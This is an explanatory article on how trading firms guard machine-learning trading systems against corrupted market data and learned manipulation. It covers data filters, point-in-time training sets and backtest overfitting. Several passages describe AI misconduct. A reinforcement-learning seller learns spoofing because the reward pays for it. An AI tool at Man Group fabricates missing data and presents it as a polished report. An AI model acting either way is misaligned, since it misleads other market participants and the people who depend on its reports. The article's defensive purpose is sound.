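# How trading firms keep machine-learning systems from learning from corrupted data or manipulating markets

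## How a learning trading system works and where it can go wrong

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets some of the terms of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The EU legal definition, as given in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), is similar. It excludes programs that only pass orders on to an exchange but can include those that determine anything more. Many trading firms now use machine learning for part of the program. Engineers fit a model to past data, and the model supplies a forecast or decision that would once have come from a rule somebody wrote.

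A learning trading system can go wrong in two ways. It may learn something false from corrupted data, meaning data that are wrong, incomplete, mistimed or planted. It may also learn that manipulative trading, which misleads others or sets artificial prices, is profitable. One example is spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Both problems are easiest to follow in the order book.

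### The order book

The order book is the exchange's list of buy and sell orders that are waiting to trade. These are limit orders, orders to trade at a stated price or better, and each waits until it trades or its owner cancels it. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $9.99 | 200 shares at $10.01 |
| 300 shares at $9.98 | 400 shares at $10.02 |

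The best bid is the highest price any buyer will pay, say $9.99, and the best offer is the lowest price any seller will accept, say $10.01. No trade happens while there is a gap between them.

Now a trader enters a limit order to buy 100 shares at $9.99. No seller will accept that price, so the order waits behind the 300 shares already bid there, because exchanges typically fill orders at the same price first come, first served (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*). The best bid now has 400 shares. A few seconds later the trader cancels, and it returns to 300. Then another trader enters an order to buy 250 shares at up to $10.02. That order takes all 200 shares at $10.01 and 50 of those at $10.02, leaving 350 shares at the new best offer of $10.02.

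Only the last of these events transferred ownership of anything, but the exchange published all of them, and a forecasting program can use them all. The cancelled order became part of everybody's data even though it cost its owner almost nothing.

### From market data to orders and back

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), follows an imaginary currency dealer through the whole process. The system first takes in market prices, the dealer's own positions, news and analysts' reports. A language model turns the news and reports into a score for market mood. The model is too slow to handle orders directly, so the dealer uses it several steps earlier in the process.

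Next the system boils the raw data down to features, the numbers that a model takes as its input. Goldblum and colleagues used a very simple one, the size-weighted average price:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a price in the book and $s_i$ is the number of shares waiting at it. For the little book above, before any of the new orders, the average is $12,001 divided by 1,200 shares, or just over $10.00. The researchers took the ten best prices on each side, computed the average every hundredth of a second for a minute, and fed the resulting 6,000 numbers to a model, which forecast whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

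The best of their nine models was right about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. These were deliberately simple models from 2020, not what a trading firm would run, but the researchers add that even profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. A modest amount of bad data could erase an advantage that small, or make a worthless model appear to have one.

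The forecast then goes to the part of the system that places orders, which has to allow for fees, delays, the queue at each price and the firm's own limits. In FMSB's example, automatic checks on price, size and position are the last step before an order reaches the market.

Afterwards the system has a record of which orders it placed, which ones traded, at what price, and what the market did next. FMSB's dealer uses this record, along with live market data, to update its models. The system's output therefore becomes part of its training data, and some of what the model learns about the market is really about the effects of the system's own orders. FMSB gives the example of a program that treats a price move caused by its own orders as a signal, so it trades faster in the same direction and pushes the price further.

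### Forecasting prices and choosing orders

By FMSB's account, the most commonly cited use of AI in trading is as an input to a larger system. Take a program that splits a big order into pieces so as to trade near the day's average price. Machine learning forecasts prices and volumes, and conventional code does the rest. A bad forecast can cost the firm a lot of money, but the program can only respond to it in ways that somebody wrote down. It is hard for such a system to invent spoofing. (The line blurs if the model forecasts how other traders will respond to each order the firm might place, and the code then picks the order with the best forecast.)

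Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, such as the order book, the number of shares it still has to sell and the time left. It then places, moves or cancels an order. Eventually it receives a reward in the form of a number, perhaps the money from the sale compared with the price at the start. Training makes the actions that led to more total reward more likely. Nobody has to write down a tactic, which makes the method both attractive and worrying. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, points out that such a model learns only that a tactic is profitable and does not assess whether it misleads anyone.

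The timing of the learning also matters. With periodic retraining, engineers collect data up to some date, fit a new version, test it and release it. Between releases the model stays the same, although its forecasts change with the market. With continuous learning, the model keeps changing while it trades. That helps when the market shifts suddenly, but it removes the pause in which a person could check the data or the new version. If a data feed goes wrong on Tuesday morning, a firm that retrains at weekends has until Saturday to notice before the model learns from the bad data, while a model that learns continuously may have changed its orders because of that data by lunchtime.

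AFM warns that later training can also weaken safeguards that worked at first, and wants firms to log versions, retraining and changes of objective. FMSB calls for real-time checks on models that update from live data. It also concedes that highly autonomous learning agents would strain the current rules on how firms test systems.

### The two failures, and how they meet

Suppose a vendor's corrupted price history for a $10 share contains a few bad ticks, which are recorded prices that were never real market prices. Each time, the price appears to drop to $1 for a second and then recover. A model trained on this history learns that sharp falls reverse immediately. It performs very well in a backtest, a trial of the strategy on past market data, because the test data contain the same errors. When a company later announces bad news and its share price falls by a third, the system keeps buying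 as the price falls.

In an invented example of manipulation, a firm trains a reinforcement-learning system to sell shares in a market simulator, an artificial market whose simulated traders react to the system's orders. The order book is the one in the table, with 600 shares wanted and 600 on offer. More or less at random, the system enters an order to *buy* 2,400 shares at $9.98. That order is unlikely to trade, because buy orders for 600 shares are ahead of it in the queue. But there now seem to be buyers for 3,000 shares, so other traders raise their bids, and the system sells 200 shares at $10.00 instead of $9.99. It then cancels the buy order. The system has gained $2, and training makes it slightly more likely to repeat the sequence. Whether this is legally spoofing depends partly on intent, which is an awkward idea to apply to a program. FMSB describes much the same tactic as a conceptual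 possibility for learning systems that trade corporate bonds, not as something it has seen.

Now suppose the system does this in a real market, and one of the traders who raised a bid is another firm's model. One of the model's features, the percentage of waiting orders that are buy orders, went from 50% to 83%. In the past, a reading that high usually came before a price rise, so the model raised its forecast and the firm paid a cent too much. This is a data problem for the firm, but a filter for bad ticks would find nothing wrong because every record is accurate. The 2,400-share order really was in the book at that price and time.

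The harm can continue after the episode, which also enters the second firm's training data. AFM distinguishes attacks that poison a model's training data from attacks that distort its live inputs, and a spoof order can do both. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing as a crude, hand-made version of the small, deliberate input changes that researchers use to fool machine-learning models. A firm that can recognise spoofing in its own orders can run a similar test on the market data it buys, though with less information, because public data feeds usually don't identify who placed an order.

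False data can also come from the news. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to AFM, the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung within minutes from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then lost the gain, and the White House denied the story. AFM treats this as a case of trading models reacting to an unverified source, but people read the post too, and it is unclear how much of the swing was due to programs.

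The safeguards act at different points along the pipeline:

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording market data | Bad ticks, gaps, wrong timestamps | Check the data before any model uses them |
| Building the training set | Look-ahead error: use of information that was not available when the decision would have been made | Keep point-in-time data, which preserve each value as it was known on each date, before later corrections |
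| Computing features | Orders or news that others planted | Limit how far one source can move a forecast |
| Training | A reward that pays for misleading others | Restrict the available actions, change the reward |
| Release and retraining | Behaviour that past data do not reveal | Test in a market simulator; require new tests and approval for a material change, one that may alter how the algorithm behaves |
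| Sending orders | Orders that are too large, too many or badly priced | Pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches the exchange; a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops the system from trading |
| Recording the firm's own orders and trades | Manipulation that shows only across many orders | Surveillance: monitoring the firm's own orders and trades for signs of manipulation |

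Pre-trade controls do more against blunders than against manipulation. They cap what a faulty model can lose, but a manipulative buy order for 2,400 shares one cent below the best bid would pass most limits on price and size. The sale and cancellation that follow reveal the manipulation. This is presumably why FMSB, which places considerable trust in such limits, also asks for independent controls that look for prohibited patterns.

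### How widely firms use machine learning, and what they disclose

AFM describes machine learning in algorithmic trading as widespread, based on a study it did in 2023. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, cites the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for covering it in new guidance to national supervisors. The latest British survey, however, found hardly any firms that let AI act on its own.

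That survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint project with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 86% of them used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades.

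Most of the contradiction disappears once forecasting is distinguished from deciding. A model that predicts prices for a conventional trading program would not ordinarily count as an agent, so a firm could use machine learning in every trade and still report no autonomous agents. The sample also includes banks and insurers, many of which do little fast trading. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This claim, too, is probably about agents, since it would be surprising if no statistical model at these firms ever triggered an order.

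FMSB says that AI in trading does not run with full autonomy, and in February 2026 it understood that nobody was using generative AI to trade directly. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly limited autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites the FMSB review for her claim about current use, so it is not independent evidence.

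There is much less public evidence about safeguards. Firms have good reasons to keep quiet, since a forecasting method loses value once rivals copy it, and a published list of surveillance alerts would help anyone who wanted to avoid them. FMSB, which drew on conversations with its own members, concludes that existing controls comprehensively manage the risks of a hypothetical currency dealer. It also says that industry best practices still need to emerge. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide AI policy or something similar, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. These figures are self-reported and cover all uses of AI, not just trading.

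So most of the public evidence comes from other sources. Rules establish what a firm must have in place, but not whether it works. Enforcement orders describe real failures in detail, but only those that someone caught. Academic simulations can show that a kind of failure is possible, though they usually use models much simpler than a trading firm's. Engineers occasionally describe a firm's practice publicly, but outsiders can seldom check what they say.

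## Checking market data before a model learns from them

A single wrong price can spoil a large data set. Suppose a firm has 10,000 one-minute returns on a share (a return is the percentage change in price), with a true standard deviation of 0.05%. Somebody's software misplaces a decimal point, so one price in the series is a tenth of what it should be. That produces a return of -90% followed by one of +900%. The other 9,998 returns hardly matter any more, and the measured standard deviation is roughly

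$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2+9^2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.09$$

or 9%, about 180 times too high.

Engineers often divide returns by their standard deviation before training so that a typical move has a size of about 1, but here it would be about 0.006. The distortion is even worse for a model that minimises squared errors, because the square of that +900% return is some 32,000 times the sum of the squares of all the good returns. Using log returns, which treat a tenfold fall and a tenfold rise as moves of equal size, only lowers the measured standard deviation to 3.3%.

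An error this large is easy to find, though. Small errors are harder, and so are absurd-looking prices at which people really traded.

### Recording what arrived

The firm should first save the raw feed exactly as it came in, so that it can redo any later check that goes wrong. Jane Street, a large trading firm, records tens of terabytes of market data a day, according to *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of its podcast Signals and Threads. It also stamps each message with the time it reached the firm's own network. Exchanges timestamp their messages too, but their clocks can be off, and Jane Street trusts its own times more, as host Ron Minsky explains in another episode, *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026). Arrival times also show when the firm could have known a price, which helps prevent look-ahead errors.

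The next check is for missing messages. Exchanges usually send market data by multicast, which delivers one stream to many receivers but does not guarantee that every message arrives, or arrives in order. Each message therefore carries a number. A receiver that gets messages 1, 2, 4 and 3 can put them back in order (Signals and Threads, 2020), and one that never gets message 3 can ask for it to be resent. Filliben (2025), in *Networking at the Speed of Light*, a talk for network engineers, also lists arbitration, which usually means that the exchange sends the same stream over two lines and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first.

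An order book is a running total, so an error from one lost message persists until something corrects the total. If a firm missed the cancellation by the trader who added 100 shares to the 300 already bid at $9.99, its book would still show 400 shares at that price, and every feature it computed from the book would be slightly wrong.

Message numbers don't help if the sender stops publishing, because no numbers are skipped. In June 2024 a software defect at IEX, a US exchange, stopped updates to its quotes for symbols from A to D in the consolidated feed, which combines quotes and trades from all US exchanges. Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024) traces the defect to the program that passed IEX's quotes to that feed. A firm that also took IEX's direct feed could presumably have noticed that the two feeds disagreed. Quantpedia's *Working with High-Frequency Tick Data* suggests a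 cruder test, which is to flag any gap between messages that is more than three standard deviations longer than the average.

If the firm cannot recover the missing data, it should leave the gap empty. Repeating the last known price creates a false run of zero returns, and drawing a straight line to the next price uses information from the future. Brownlees and Gallo (2006), in *Financial Econometric Analysis at Ultra–High Frequency*, recommend treating such intervals as missing. AI tools can also fill gaps with invented data. Matthew Bell, a data scientist at the hedge fund manager Man Group, described one that did this when it found that a database was offline, then presented the data in a polished report. According to A-Team Insight's *How Much Hedge Fund Alpha Is Lost Before the Model Even Runs?*, Bell noticed the report because it was unusually impressive, and it had not yet reached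 a researcher.

### Splits, dividends and units

Some real price changes do not reflect a profit or loss. If a company splits each share into ten, a $500 share becomes ten $50 shares, and an unadjusted price history shows a 90% fall. The firm has to divide the earlier prices by ten and multiply the earlier share counts by ten. Dividends have a similar but smaller effect. A share that closes at $10.00 and then trades without the right to a 20-cent dividend should open near $9.80, other things being equal, so the firm multiplies the earlier prices by 0.98.

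A firm also needs to keep the original prices, because traders placed their orders at $500, not at the adjusted $50, and features that depend on the minimum price step make no sense on adjusted prices.

Units cause similar trouble. One supplier may quote a futures contract in dollars and another in cents. Crude oil is quoted per barrel, but the futures contract covers a thousand barrels. Eric Mannes, who helps lead Jane Street's work on data from outside exchanges, warns that mixing up such units can make a trade a hundred times too large. Mannes's colleague In Young Cho, who helps lead the firm's machine-learning research, recommends starting with a data set small enough to check by hand, because it is hard to guess which checks matter when starting with a billion rows.

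### The false Berkshire Hathaway prices of June 2024

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, but this may take hours. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares closed at $627,400 on Friday 31 May 2024. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reports that at around 9:50 the following Monday morning, about a dozen trades went through at $185.10.

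The trouble began in the consolidated feed, whose operator had been introducing new software. The feed sent out wrong price bands, the limits outside which a share may not trade, for up to 40 shares. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, the feed normally calculates these bands from the average trade price over the previous five minutes. A share can trade at almost any price when its order book is empty, and Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading told Global Trading that the wrong bands led brokers to cancel their orders, which practically emptied the books.

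People traded at $185.10, so it was not a recording mistake, and a firm that compared the New York Stock Exchange's own feed with the consolidated one would probably have found the same trades in both. Comparing the price with that of a related security would have been much more useful. Berkshire's Class B shares, which are a claim on the same company, were down only 1.1% at the time, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024).

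The exchange said it would cancel every trade made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. There were also trades at unusually high prices. While trading was halted, some Interactive Brokers customers entered orders to buy at whatever price was available, apparently hoping for $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the price reached $741,971.39. The broker asked the exchanges to cancel the trades at the highest prices, and they refused at about 6:30 that evening. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) puts its loss at about $48 million. Business Insider reported that the shares closed at $631,110.

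A price history that follows the exchange's decisions therefore omits $185.10 but includes a peak nearly 18% above the day's close. Keeping the peak seems right, because it cost somebody money and buy orders could pile up during another halt. But a researcher should be able to find out that the peak followed a malfunction.

The cancelled trades, like bad ticks, should not count as returns. They should still stay in the raw record, with the time of the cancellation, because any program running at 9:50 received those prices as genuine.

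### A filter for bad ticks

The exchange's corrections will not cover every error, so firms also need a statistical filter. Brownlees and Gallo published a simple one, which compares each price with its neighbours. It keeps the price $p_i$ if

$$|p_i-\bar p_i(k)|<3s_i(k)+\gamma$$

and removes it otherwise. Here $k$ is the number of neighbouring prices, about half from before and half from after, all on the same day. The trimmed mean $\bar p_i(k)$ is their average without the most extreme 10% at each end, and $s_i(k)$ is their standard deviation. The constant $\gamma$ is a small allowance, a multiple of the minimum price step. Without it, a run of identical prices would have a standard deviation of zero, and the filter would reject the next one-cent move.

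Take these ten prices and, for simplicity, use all ten as the neighbourhood:

$10.00, $10.01, $10.00, $10.01, $10.02, **$1.00**, $10.01, $10.02, $10.01, $10.00

Trimming 10% from each end removes the $1.00 and one of the $10.02s. The other eight prices have a mean of $10.0075 and a standard deviation of $0.0071. With $\gamma$ at two cents, the threshold is 3 × 0.0071 + 0.02, or about $0.041. The price of $1.00 is $9.0075 from the mean, so it is discarded. The $10.02s are just over a cent from the mean, so they are kept.

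The standard deviation should also come from the trimmed prices, although the paper's wording is ambiguous on this point. If it were calculated from all ten prices, it would be $2.85, and the threshold would rise to $8.57. The filter would still reject $1.00, but if the bad price were $9.70 instead, including it in the calculation would raise the threshold just enough for it to pass.

The filter has a bigger weakness when several errors occur together. If one of the $10.01 prices were changed to $1.00, there would be two bad prices. Trimming would remove only one of them, the other would raise the threshold to about $9.57, and both would pass. A longer window helps, up to a point. Brownlees and Gallo preferred $k=60$, which trims six prices at each end. But if 12 of the 60 prices were Berkshire trades at $185.10 and the rest were near $622,000, the bad prices would be about $544,000 from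 the trimmed mean. The threshold would be about $623,000, so the filter would keep all 12. A filter that used medians for both the centre and the spread would reject them.

The filter made a large difference to its designers' data. They tried it on 363,527 records of General Electric trades from April 2002. With $k=60$ and $\gamma$ at two cents, it removed 647 of them, or 0.18%. This cut the number of apparent price moves of ten cents or more by a quarter, from 1,122 to 844, and raised the average time between such moves from about 7 minutes to more than 9. It also considerably changed the settings of a model that forecast those waiting times. In the journal version of the paper, Brownlees and Gallo add that cleaning the data at all mattered more than which filter they used.

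Nobody knows how many of the 647 were errors. With $\gamma$ at six cents the filter removed only 302, so the other 345 exceeded the stricter threshold by less than four cents. Some of these 345 may well have been ordinary trades. The researchers chose the stricter setting by looking at charts.

### Real crashes that look like errors

A firm that tries to remove every error will also remove some true prices, often the ones a model could learn most from. On 20 April 2020, a crude oil future settled below zero because storage was filling up and few traders were willing to take the oil. An Interactive Brokers guide to cleaning data lists a check for zero or negative prices as the simplest test, but that check would have deleted this correct price. Mannes recalls that the negative price broke many assumptions in trading and risk systems.

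A filter that accepts only prices in whole cents would also discard useful data. US exchanges generally can't quote shares in fractions of a cent, so a trade at $10.0003 looks like a mistake, but brokers' wholesalers often give small investors discounts of less than a cent. Hudson River Trading's *How HRT Thinks About Data* (2022) explains that the share of such trades is a rough measure of how much small investors are trading.

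Verousis and ap Gwilym (2010), in *An improved algorithm for cleaning Ultra High-Frequency data*, argue that earlier filters tended to "overscrub". They want filters to account for the minimum price step, the price level and current volatility as well as the distribution of returns. Quantpedia similarly criticizes inexperienced analysts for often removing anything that looks irregular. Overscrubbing matters more for a learning system than for a program with fixed rules, because a person writing rules can remember that crashes happen even if the data omits them. Cho remarked that a financial crisis seems to happen roughly every year.

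One way to tell a crash from a data error is to check for trades at prices between the old and the new. In *Fact or friction*, Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014) studied share and currency prices recorded to the millisecond and found that true jumps are rare. Much of what looks like a jump in less detailed data is a burst of volatility, with trades at many prices along the way. So if a share falls from $10 to $7 through dozens of trades on several exchanges, and related shares fall too, the fall is probably real. A lone trade at $7 between two at $10 is more likely to be an error.

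Using later prices also helps the filter accept real price changes. If the share falls to $7 and stays there, half the neighbours are near $7 and the new price passes. A live filter has only past prices. It would reject the first trade at $7, and if it also left rejected prices out of its window, it would keep rejecting the true price for the rest of the day. A firm that uses later prices to filter its training data but trades with a live filter is therefore giving its model two different kinds of data.

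### Deleting, capping and flagging

The firm must also decide what to do with the prices its filter rejects. It can delete them, flag them, or cap the returns, which means replacing any return beyond some limit with the limit itself. Here is what happens with a cap of 0.5%, ten times the standard deviation in the opening example:

| Treatment | Bad tick of $1 on a $10 share | Real fall of a third in one minute |
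|---|---|---|
| Delete | Vanishes | Vanishes if the filter rejects it |
| Cap | Fall of 0.5%, then rise of 0.5% | Fall of 0.5% |
| Flag | Stays, with a warning | Stays, with a warning |

Capping brings the standard deviation back down from 9% to 0.05%. But the model can still learn that sudden falls reverse at once, and capping makes a real crash indistinguishable from a minute of bad data. Deletion is cleaner when the firm is sure of the error, for instance because the exchange has cancelled the trade. When the firm is unsure, flagging is the better default, since it is the only one of the three methods that a later researcher can undo without going back to the raw feed. But every program that reads the data then has to handle the flag correctly.

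Jane Street's system for collecting records of the firm's own trades sometimes received a trade without the order that led to it. When that happened, the system silently invented one. Ella Ehrlich, an engineer on the system, says in Signals and Threads' *Swapping the Engine out of a Moving Race Car* (2022) that the team now thinks this was a mistake. By the time the team came to that view, many other programs relied on every trade having an order. A price filter that substitutes plausible values without flagging them could create the same sort of dependence.

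Flagged records can go into quarantine, a separate store that training programs do not read. They stay there until the exchange issues a correction, another feed shows whether they are right, or a person decides what to do with them. The answer may come too late for that day's training. On the day of the Berkshire trades, the exchanges did not rule on the high prices until 6:30 in the evening, half an hour too late for a firm that retrained at six. Quarantine also needs a deadline and somebody responsible for it, because records that are never reviewed are in effect deleted from the training data.

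Finally, the firm should log each correction, with the old value, the new one, the reason, the time and the person or program that made it. Man Group's database, ArcticDB, keeps earlier versions, so a researcher can retrieve a data set as it stood at a chosen moment. Bell gives a practical reason for such records. When a signal moves unexpectedly, the market may have moved, the vendor may have revised its history, the links between data and securities may have changed, or an upgrade may have broken something. Without a record of where the data came from, the firm can't tell which. Bell and a fellow panellist from another investment firm agreed that growing funds neglect this record first. (A data vendor sponsored the discussion, but it is a believable complaint.)

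### How to tell that a filter is wrong

Effie Baram, who leads a data engineering team at the investment firm Two Sigma, told the Data Engineering Podcast that when she supplied research data from trading systems about ten years earlier, the quality requirements were very high but nobody had defined them. Firms' public accounts generally describe good habits rather than error rates, so what follows is mostly reasoning about what should work.

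The most direct test is to plant errors in data that the firm has already checked and count how many the filter catches. The planted errors should include long runs of bad prices as well as single ones, given how the Brownlees and Gallo filter fails. The firm also needs to count the good prices that the filter rejects. Suppose one price in 10,000 is bad, and a filter catches 99% of errors and wrongly rejects 0.1% of good prices. In a million prices, it catches 99 of the 100 errors but also rejects about 1,000 good prices, so more than nine-tenths of the prices it removes are good.

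The firm can also test the filter on known crises. A filter that deletes the negative oil price or the trades in the 98 seconds after Berkshire reopened is too strict, even if it performs well on average. Another check is to plot rejections by time of day. A cluster in volatile minutes suggests that the filter may be deleting real prices, but recording errors may also become more common when trading is fast, so someone has to compare a sample of the rejected prices with another feed.

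Firms can also benefit from training the model on several versions of the data, with looser and stricter filters. If a strategy makes money with $\gamma$ at six cents and loses money at two, its profit probably depends on the disputed prices, and someone should check those prices individually before trusting the backtest. The comparison has to extend to the model's orders. Strange Loop's *Trusting Your Data Science Pipelines* describes how every component can work as intended while the whole pipeline gives unstable results, which is why Two Sigma set up a team for this kind of problem.

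## Building training sets from what was known at the time

A filter for bad ticks cannot catch a correct number that nobody had at the time. Suppose a company reports on 5 May that it earned 80 cents a share in the quarter to 31 March. On 10 November it admits an accounting error and cuts the figure to 50 cents, and its share price falls. A database that stores one value per quarter now shows 50 cents under the date 31 March. A model trained on that database learns that weak spring earnings come before an autumn fall, and in a backtest it sells the share months before outsiders had any reason to.

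Point-in-time data prevent this by keeping both values, each with the date on which it became available:

| Earnings per share | Quarter ended | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 31 March | 5 May |
| 50 cents | 31 March | 10 November |

The program that builds the training set finds no figure for this quarter when the decision is dated April, 80 cents when it is dated June, and 50 cents when it is dated December. The June figure is wrong, but the model should train on it anyway, because a live model in June would have had no better figure.

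Economic statistics go through similar revisions. ALFRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's archive, keeps the successive versions, and *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) used it to rebuild what was public in each of 258 months. Other data can be harder to recover, because a vendor that overwrote its old values no longer has them to sell.

Calculations can also leak future information into training data. Engineers who scale returns by their standard deviation must compute it from earlier data only. If they use the standard deviation for 2015 to 2024, the scaled returns for 2019 will reflect large price swings that happened later.

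### Publication times

The date of a news item is often too coarse to show whether a trader could have acted on it at a given price. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on large US shares: buy for a day after a headline says that a company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bet on a fall after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date and trades at the closing price, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. With headlines matched by publication time and trades at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103 basis points each in the first test, because the rule traded at a closing price set before the news was published.

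That profit depended on two errors occurring together. When Wang showed evening headlines to trading agents built on language models but filled their orders at the next open, the agents did no better than they did without the headlines, because the price had already moved.

If a headline has a date but no time, Wang treats it as published at the end of the day. It is better to err late, because a timestamp that is too early adds false profit to the results, while one that is too late only leaves out some real profit.

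Wang also describes a test that a firm could run on its own code to find leaks. The firm picks a day, replaces every later price and headline with random ones, and rebuilds the model's inputs up to that day. If any input changes, it was built using information from the future. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the test caught all 48 leaks Wang planted. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. It also can't detect a headline with the wrong timestamp or a badly chosen list of companies.

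### Companies that dropped out

A researcher who tests a strategy on today's members of a share index leaves out the companies that went bankrupt or shrank, an error called survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured it for an Indian index that now has 252 members but had 1,437 at some point during the nine years studied. A test on current members omitted 1,185 of those companies and showed a return of 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for the full set.

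The Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns, differed much less. It was 1.160 for the survivors and 1.063 for the full set. Some of the missing companies had grown too large for a small-company index rather than failed.

Wang's data contain a similar effect. Equal investments in the 56 large companies on the list returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The list dates from 2026, so it favours companies that did well after 2020. In 2026, the same shares did slightly worse than the fund.

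The remedy is a membership list with the dates each company joined and left, and prices that run until the company stopped trading and include whatever shareholders received in a bankruptcy or takeover. The dates are needed because pooling every company that was ever a member lets later information into the test. If a tiny company joined in 2022 because its price had tripled, a test that includes it in 2020 benefits from a gain that investors could not have known about then.

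### Labels that run into the test period

A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Suppose that after the close each day, a model forecasts a share's return over the next five trading days. Researchers train it on days 1 to 100 and start testing on day 101. The split looks clean, but the first test label covers the returns of days 102 to 106, and several training labels cover some of the same days:

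| Training day | Returns in its label | Days shared with the first test label |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 97–101 | 0 |
| 97 | 98–102 | 1 |
| 98 | 99–103 | 2 |
| 99 | 100–104 | 3 |
| 100 | 101–105 | 4 |

If daily returns are independent and equally variable, the labels of days 100 and 101 have a correlation of 0.8. Slow-moving features, such as volatility over the past 20 days, are also nearly the same on both days. A flexible model can therefore memorise what followed day 100 and appear to forecast what followed day 101.

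Purging removes the training examples whose labels overlap the test labels, here days 97 to 100. A live model fitted on the evening of day 100 would also lack the label for day 96, because that label needs the closing price of day 101. So the researchers should drop five days, 96 to 100. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) likewise removes five days on each side of a test block.

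Shuffling the days at random before splitting them makes the problem much worse. If a firm splits the days into five random groups and tests on one, a typical test day has about six training days whose labels overlap its own. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) rules out shuffling for any data of this kind.

Some tests put the test block in the middle, with training data before and after it. If the block covers days 101 to 120, its last label runs to day 125, so purging also removes days 121 to 124. But 20-day volatility on day 125 is still calculated from the same prices as the test labels, so an embargo drops more training days after the block. Both methods come from a 2018 book by Marcos López de Prado, a researcher and investment manager.

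Many researchers also call a gap *before* the test an embargo. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) trains on 500 days, chooses between models on the next 60, discards the next 20 because some of its features look back 20 days, and tests on the 125 after that. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) calls for a gap longer than the longest feature window, the forecast horizon and any delay added together. In its own case that meant more than 80 days, and it used 140.

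A gap of 140 trading days seems stricter than necessary when all the training data are older than the test data. A live model can look back at prices from its training period, so the firm needs to remove only the examples whose labels are incomplete when the test begins. A longer gap makes the test more independent, but 140 trading days excludes over half a year of the most recent data from training. Before live trading, the firm can refit the model on every example whose label is complete.

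### The best of many backtests

Even a perfectly timed data set will mislead a researcher who tries enough strategies on it. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by luck. If the researcher tries $N$ independent worthless strategies on $Y$ years of daily data, the best annual Sharpe ratio will on average be about

$$S_0\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Y}}\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

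where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $e$ is about 2.718. This gives:

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

The best of a hundred random strategies will typically reach a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 in a year of data, high enough to delight most investors. Using more data lowers this chance result a lot, but trying fewer strategies lowers it less than one might hope, because the best result grows slowly with the number tried.

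The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014, compares a backtest with $S_0$ instead of with zero. As *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat S+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of daily returns, and both Sharpe ratios are daily (the annual ratios divided by about 16). The skewness $\gamma_3$ describes how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ describes how often extreme returns occur. A strategy that usually makes a little and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness, which makes a good backtest less convincing.

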